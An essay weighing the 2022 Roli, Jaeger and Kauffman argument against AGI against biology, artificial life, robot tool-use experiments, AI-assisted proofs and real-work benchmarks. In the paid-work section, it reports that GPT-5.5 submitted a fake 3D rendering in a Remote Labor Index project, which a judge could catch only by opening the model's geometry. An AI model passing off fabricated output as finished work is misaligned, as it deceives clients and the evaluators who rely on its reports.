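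Levin's earlier conversation with the philosopher Matthew Segall includes a simple example of what Levin means. If evolution has to find a particular triangle and has found two of the angles, it doesn't have to search for the third, because the three must add up to 180 degrees. A machine would benefit in the same way. But the example requires only geometry. Nathan Sweet, commenting on Segall's account of the conversation, asked whether adding a Platonic space changes any prediction, and argued that if it doesn't, the addition is unnecessary. That seems right, and Levin's case against a sharp divide between organisms and machines doesn't depend on a Platonic space.

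Researchers who accept organizational closure also disagree about how sharply it separates organisms from machines. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a general critique of computational theories of mind, treats closure as all or nothing, so that gradually adding mechanical parts can't turn a machine into a living system. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a general theory of agency, treats a purpose that comes from a system's own organization as one sign among several, which can't by itself separate every organism from every possible machine. Neither responds directly to the 2022 paper. One difficulty for the strict view is that people can't make vitamin C, which several of their enzymes need. A defender can reasonably class the vitamin as raw material and the enzymes as part of the organization, but the sharp distinction then depends partly on how one classifies the parts.

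### Jaeger against Levin

Jaeger attacked Levin's work in a blog post called "Why TAME is lame". The title refers to Levin's *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)* (2021), which offers a single experimental framework for evolved, engineered and hybrid minds. According to a participant in the online philosophy forum thread *Where Does the Mind Start. Michael Levin offers some clarity*, Jaeger accuses Levin of a bait and switch in which he speaks expansively of cells having minds and intelligence, but falls back on ordinary control loops and software when asked for an explanation. *Naturalizing relevance realization* makes a calmer version of the complaint, citing Levin as a particularly strong example of someone who treats agency as information processing.

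Segall (2024), in *Some Philosophical Implications of Michael Levin's New Paradigm Biology*, replied that he shared some of Jaeger's concerns but not his view of Levin's motives, and he found the personal tone unnecessary. He took Levin to be attributing minds to cells wherever that helped with predictions, while leaving the metaphysics open. He also asked whether Levin, in blurring the line between organisms and machines, meant that apparent machines are more like organisms than people thought, or that organisms are just algorithms for engineers to hack.

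The 2026 paper favours the first reading. Levin presents it as a research programme, not an answer to Jaeger, but it makes the charge of computationalism hard to sustain and, if anything, makes the charge of vagueness easier to bring.

### Does agency explain anything?

Jaeger and Levin at least agree that agency is a useful idea in biology. DiFrisco and Gawne disputed this in a 2024 critique, "Biological agency: a concept without a research program". Ball's *A response to 'Biological agency'* quotes them as holding that an organism's goals are outcomes that raise its inclusive fitness, roughly its success in passing on genes, including those it shares with relatives. On this view, being goal-directed is the same as being adapted. They also argue that goals explain nothing unless they can be detected separately from the behaviour they are supposed to explain. The dispute is about biology,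 not AGI, but if they are right, natural selection is the source of goals, and Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman lose their reason for tying goals to self-maintenance.

Ball, a science writer, replies that agency is a phenomenon to be explained, like photosynthesis, and not a rival to natural selection. Knowing that foxes evolved to chase hares doesn't tell us which way a hare will turn or whether a particular fox will think the chase worth the effort. Likewise, saying that hunger is adaptive doesn't explain how it works. Ball accepts that goals should be detectable and points to the decision-making circuits in the fox's brain.

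Ball has the stronger argument in this exchange, because knowing why a trait evolved doesn't replace knowing how it works. But his defence of agency does little to support the 2022 paper. Ball thinks that evolved mechanisms produce agency and that scientists can explain it in mechanistic terms. He imagines tiny particles that chase one another and turn out to be programmed nanobots, and he is willing to call their behaviour goal-directed, wherever that goal-directedness came from. He also hopes that a theory of agency would show what a robot or an AI system needs to have real agency. Someone can therefore believe firmly in biological agency and still regard artificial agency as an engineering problem.

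### Machines that maintain themselves

If goals require self-maintenance, a program might meet the requirement, since it can already restore its damaged files and move to another server when one fails. But it still depends on people to make and replace the chips. *Conscious enactive computation* (2018), which predates the 2022 paper, explains why enactivists, who hold that minds arise from the activity of living bodies, would say a program doesn't qualify. In their view, closed feedback loops aren't enough for organizational closure, because the system has to build itself, which computers don't do. Jaeger made a similar point about language models in an interview with Sheffield, *How you think about minds influences how you view the world*. Somebody can save a model to a disk and restart it, whereas an organism's cells keep working to stay alive even when it sleeps.

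Jaeger argues that even if the program controlled the chip factory, something would still have to make the factory's machines, and the machines that made those, and so on until someone outside the system intervened.

This argument works against a factory that makes only chips, but not against one whose machines can together make every machine in the factory. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of such a system. A constructor builds whatever a tape describes, including another constructor, and a copier duplicates the tape for the new machine. Somebody has to build the first such factory, but cells have the same difficulty, since every cell alive today came from an earlier cell. Jaeger calls the origin of life "the mother of a starting problem". A factory that rebuilt itself completely would be vastly harder to make than a program that backs itself up. Jaeger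 is right that no existing computer comes close to rebuilding itself, but that is a fact about current technology.

Roli and colleagues accept that machines built from living cells might escape the limit they propose. In 2026 Jaeger allowed for more possibilities, including minds based on entirely alien chemistries, though he thought today's metal and silicate technology was probably too rigid. So Roli and colleagues' claim is about one kind of machine, in which software runs on hardware that it doesn't make. That is still a bold claim, but it is much narrower than people may assume when they hear that AGI is impossible.

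The exception for living cells also exposes a gap in the argument. A robot built from muscle cells would have parts that work to stay alive, but it wouldn't follow that the robot wanted to open a coconut. Bacteria have had organizational closure for more than three billion years without any of them becoming generally intelligent. Something else must make the difference between a bacterium and a person, such as a nervous system or years of learning. Roli and colleagues need to explain why that ingredient could work only in something with a metabolism. If living cells supply the wants of Levin's half-engineered being and computer chips do the searching, it's unclear why the chips couldn't find the new use.

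### Artificial life

Roli and colleagues rely on the same premise when they claim that simulated evolution can never be truly open-ended. In Avida, some lineages of digital creatures evolve into predators or parasites, yet such simulations tend to get stuck at a certain level of complexity. Roli and colleagues call this failure comprehensive and say that the creatures' lack of agency could explain it, because without agency they would stay within their initial ontology. Jaeger had argued earlier that the organizational continuity that lets a cell reproduce and evolve also lets it act for itself.

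The stalling is real evidence, but there are more ordinary explanations for it. Simulated worlds are tiny and simple compared with a pond, and they run very briefly compared with the history of life. A population might run out of things to adapt to whether or not its members are agents. Researchers could separate the two explanations by making the simulated worlds much richer and seeing whether populations get further before they stall.

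The 2022 paper's account of initial ontologies fits Avida's usual set-up well, because experimenters reward the creatures for performing particular logical operations and so decide what is worth doing. Tierra, an older simulation by the ecologist Thomas Ray, is a harder case. Ray started with a program that copied itself, and let the copies mutate. Shorter programs soon appeared that had lost their own copying code and used their neighbours' instead. Ray hadn't written parasitism into the simulation, but his instruction set made it possible, so by the paper's standard it doesn't count as new.

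Real bacteria might fail the same test. In the biologist Richard Lenski's long-running experiment, a population of *E. coli* evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen after more than 31,000 generations. The citrate was in the flasks from the beginning, and chemistry had always allowed a cell to get energy from it. If Tierra's parasites don't count as new because the instruction set already allowed them, it's hard to see why feeding on citrate should. Roli and colleagues could reply that nobody knows everything chemistry allows, whereas a programmer writes the instruction set, but Ray didn't know everything his instruction set allowed even though he wrote it.

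## Tests of whether machines find new uses

The closest the 2022 paper comes to an experiment is an imaginary robot that has to open a coconut with an engine block. The robot can't tell which of its random discoveries matter, so Roli and colleagues call its route to the goal "blind luck over some unknown time scale". For example, it may rate tipping the block over no higher than pushing it aside, even though the falling block could crack a coconut lying next to it.

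That fairly describes a robot that moves at random and learns only from complete success. But a robot could count a dented shell as better than an intact one, or try movements in a physics simulator before making them. Engineers have since tested parts of this, though not to answer the 2022 paper.

### A rock for a hammer

In *Developing Intelligent Robots that Grasp Affordance* (2022), Gerald Loeb, a biomedical engineer at the University of Southern California, proposed a design for a robot that improvises. The robot stores each object as a record of what it did to the object and what it felt as a result. Driving a nail involves only some of those actions. If the robot has no hammer, it searches its memory for the object that felt most like a hammer during those actions, and finds a rock. It then uses the grip it learned for rocks, because the grip for hammers wouldn't fit.

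Loeb's robot ranks objects by how they behave when it does something specific with them. This is neither a deduction from hammers to rocks nor a random search. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman may be right that an object's uses have no natural order, but this ranking doesn't depend on one.

Loeb's evidence comes from a machine that identifies materials by touch. After each stroke, it calculates which movement would best separate the remaining candidates. In a test on 117 flat materials, it reached 95% accuracy with a median of five movements, and a commercial version later reached 98% on 500 materials with a median of three. These tests measured recognition of materials the machine had already touched, and it didn't have to use any of them.

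In the design, the robot would also start a new category when an object matches nothing in memory. Roli and colleagues say a robot can't do this, so this step matters most here, but Loeb writes that it "remains to be implemented and tested". He still sees no fundamental reason why a robot couldn't recognise affordances as well as a young child does. An infant makes tens of millions of exploratory movements, which would wear out a mechanical hand, so he suggests doing most of the learning in simulation.

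### Canes, crates and a toy shoe

Akbulut, Satheesh and colleagues (2026) at Brown University tested something closer to the coconut problem in *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning*. Their robots could already do a task with one tool and had to find a substitute among everyday objects. In the first task, a robot arm that had used a toy hockey stick to pull a puck had to choose among canes, crowbars, a selfie stick and other objects. The second task was to scoop sweets from a bowl without the usual wooden spoon. The possible substitutes included a plastic cup and a toy shoe. In the third, a four-legged robot needed something to step on to reach a high shelf.

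The system first prompts OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a language model that also accepts images, to suggest which features of the original tool might affect whether the task succeeds. An editing program then produces altered versions of the tool, such as a hockey stick with a shorter shaft or a different angle at the end, and a simulated robot tries each one. If changing a feature changes the success rate, the system keeps that feature and records the range of values that work. It then estimates whether each new object falls within those ranges.

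To score the methods, the researchers tried every object on the real robots. If four objects worked, for instance, a method's score was the share of those four that appeared in its top four choices.

| Task | Brown University method | GPT-5.2 with a photograph | Simulation with a 3D model of every object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling a puck | 90% | 20% | 100% |
| Scooping sweets | 40% | 0% | 50% |
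| Reaching a shelf | 66.7% | 0% | 100% |

An older vision model tied with the method on the shelf task. Scooping was hard even with complete 3D models.

Akbulut and colleagues start from a premise very similar to that of the 2022 paper, which they don't discuss. They call it "impractical to assume that all" of an object's features "can be listed", and note that a hockey stick's angled head matters for pulling but not for use as a paperweight. They then generate some features and test them by changing one at a time and seeing whether the result changes. This is a practical answer to the coconut robot's difficulty in telling "hard and sharp" from "move to the left".

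The experiment is easier than the coconut problem in one important way, because the Brown robots began with a working tool and varied it, whereas the coconut robot has to get its first success from nothing. People also chose the goals, taught the robots the original skill and put the candidate objects in front of them. GPT-5.2 missed about 4% of the relevant features, and no later stage can recover a feature it never suggests, although the system can request more features when a tool fails.

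The uses weren't new to the world either. People have long hooked things with canes and stood on crates, and GPT-5.2's training data presumably includes descriptions of this. But that knowledge alone wasn't enough for it to score well, as its results with a photograph show. The improvement came from trying things in simulation, and the system could not have learned from text whether a particular crowbar was too heavy for a particular robot arm.

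Other work leaves much less for the machine to find. In *Trimming the Long-Tail of Visual World Modeling Evaluation* (2026), a language model proposes unconventional tools for test scenarios, such as a coin in place of a screwdriver. The model's prompt includes the attributes the tool must have and a graph that connects objects with what they can do. Roli and colleagues' description of a program that recombines predefined elements fits this case well.

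### Bricks, knives and books

The Alternative Uses Task is a standard psychological test of whether someone can think of new uses. Participants list unusual uses for an ordinary object, much like in Kauffman's screwdriver example.

*Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) collected 1,739 uses for a brick and 1,686 for a knife from 241 people. It compared the brick uses with ten from each of 66 language models. Its title states its conclusion. The study compared which ideas people and models came up with, so even a gap in the models' favour wouldn't show that the ideas work.

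Some versions of the test don't require the proposed uses to work. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) tested models on sixteen common objects, with a prompt that allowed silly and impractical ideas. A language model could do very well on this version without suggesting anything that would open a coconut or help someone with a leaking ceiling.

A high score also does not mean that a use is absent from the training data. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) reproduces a five-point originality scale that compares each answer with an object's known uses. Using a book to weigh something down scores two, using it as a plate scores three, and wearing it as a hat scores four. Many people have held a book over their heads in the rain, and some have probably written about it. To show that a model had found a use on its own, researchers would have to search its training data or give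 it an object invented after its training ended.

### Who chose the variables?

In response to deep learning, Roli and colleagues argued that people still choose a network's variables and objective. They added that a program with no bias would be no better off, because any accidental regularity would count as meaningful and the program would have no basis for choosing one over another.

The Brown experiment supports half of this reply, since people chose the objective but not the features. Nobody at Brown specified that shaft length matters for pulling and blade thickness doesn't. GPT-5.2 generated the candidate features, and the simulator eliminated some of them. One can still say that OpenAI chose the form of GPT-5.2's inputs and its training objective, but neither choice specifies that a stick's length matters.

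A year after the joint paper, Jaeger addressed language models directly in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), which proposes replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "algorithmic mimicry". Jaeger argues that a language model's task is to find correlations in huge datasets to complete phrases, and that it always acts on behalf of a person or an organisation because someone else gave it that task. Jaeger also counts every correlation in the training data, however subtle, as part of the model's ontology, because the data already contained it.

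That last move makes the ontology very large. If it includes everything implicit in much of what people have written about tools, materials and accidents, being confined to it is not much of a handicap in opening a coconut. "Mimicry" is an odd word for the simulated trials, because the Brown robots weren't copying anyone's answer. It fits better when GPT-5.2 proposes a feature that people often mention.

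Jaeger also makes a testable claim. He accepts that algorithms outperform people at many well-defined tasks, including intricate proofs with many steps, but says they "cannot compete with us" when a task requires common sense about a situation or involves an ill-defined problem. Mathematics and paid work provide evidence about both kinds of task.

### Mathematics

The 2022 paper grants AI less ability in mathematics than Jaeger did a year later. It cites Andrew Wiles's comparison of doing mathematics to searching for the light switch in each room of a dark mansion. It treats finding each switch as an insight and says that insight isn't algorithmic. Freethink's coverage of the paper used the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, as an example of what AI could not do.

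On 18 October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that waves can focus extremely sharply only for a short time. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, and the new proof covers every dimension. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that the key step was a newly constructed auxiliary differential equation. A day later OpenAI had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

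The auxiliary equation, like a cork in a rag, is brought in from outside the problem because it helps. Roli and colleagues could say that it was already implicit in the axioms of mathematics, but so was Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

A month later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checking programs had accepted the proof.

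This result is harder to interpret as evidence because a person did part of the thinking. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account. Alpöge decided to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and found the corresponding situation for the real problem. After that, in his words, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". For example, the argument repeats an operation called a theta lift, and Claude suggested that a sum of length *X* needed a chain of about √*X* theta lifts. Alpöge expected this suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians, and he counted tens of such moments.

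Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of claims about AI, argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026) that the proof needed extensive human guidance and that current AI couldn't have produced it alone. He may well be right about this proof, and he wasn't defending the 2022 paper. But that paper's argument depends on the stronger claim that none of the insights came from the machine, which Alpöge's account contradicts. The local smoothing proof is harder to explain by human guidance, since OpenAI presented it as the work of its models.

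Roli and colleagues compare the coconut robot's search with Wiles's walk through dark rooms. They say that in both cases each step is a fresh insight and nobody can tell how close the end is. If the comparison is good, the new proofs are also evidence against the claim about the robot. Part of the explanation may be that a search in mathematics offers more guidance than this description suggests. Alpöge first tried his ideas in a simpler setting, and a robot could similarly test an engine block on a walnut before trying a coconut.

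These results do not contradict Jaeger's later position, because he had already counted long proofs among the things machines can do. But that view is hard to reconcile with the 2022 paper he co-wrote, which uses mathematics to show that algorithms cannot capture even a rule-bound activity.

People also chose what to prove. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that in early October OpenAI released work by a model that had attempted about 4,000 open problems, which it had not chosen itself, and obtained results on 372. It solved 63% of those 372 in full. Sometimes, though, a model produces a result that nobody asked for. When someone at Anthropic had earlier asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, it failed but came back with a different theorem. Claude volunteered to write this up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

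### Paid work

Most jobs, unlike mathematical problems, don't come with a definition of success. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI developed the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a human professional 11.5 hours, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Human judges compare the agent's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

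The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% by July 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 that November. These results make it hard to maintain that algorithms can't compete on work of this kind. Jaeger could reply that the projects aren't truly ill-defined, because each comes with a client's brief and the necessary files. That objection has some merit, because working out what the client wants is often the hardest part of a job, and here a person had done much of it.

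The machines' weaknesses are also where one might expect them on Kauffman's account. Recognising good work without written criteria seems to have been harder for these systems than producing some. In the July round, AI judges rated GPT-5.5's work nearly three times as highly as human judges did. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake rendering, which a judge could detect only by opening the model and inspecting its geometry.

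The research group Epoch AI found a similar shortfall when it gave models its own staff's tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models averaged 65% on its scoring guide. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models it tested met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. So people still did this work better in late 2026. But the best score on the Remote Labor Index had risen more than sixteenfold in thirteen months, which makes the shortfall look more like a gap in ability than the kind of limit that Roli and colleagues describe.

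None of these tests required a machine to choose its own goals, so they do not test the claim that machines have no goals of their own. They are evidence against the inference that Roli and colleagues draw from it, that a system without its own goals can find only the uses its designers put in. Engineers set the Brown robots' goals, and the robots still found most of the objects that would pull a puck.

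### Telling a mimic from an agent

The last objection Roli and colleagues raise to their own argument, which they call "quite serious", is that no test may be able to distinguish a sophisticated mimic from a true agent. They reply that their theory of agency also explains self-repair, and that without the theory they couldn't have asked the questions in their paper.

An observer can check for self-repair, but it is a test for life and not for general intelligence. One could open up a cell and a data centre and find that only the cell makes its own parts, and the result would be the same whether or not the data centre's programs could work out how to open a coconut. Being able to ask whether algorithms lack agency also doesn't help to show that they lack it.

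The objection also challenges the paper's main claim, that algorithms "cannot jury-rig". If the claim is true, a practical test should easily expose a machine that only mimics jury-rigging, such as asking it to fix a leaking ceiling with a cork, a rag and some tape. If no test can expose the machine, then it can fix the ceiling, and the claim is false. Jaeger avoids this problem by distinguishing real agency from a simulation of it. A machine might then do everything a resourceful person does without counting as an agent, but it would still have fixed the leak.
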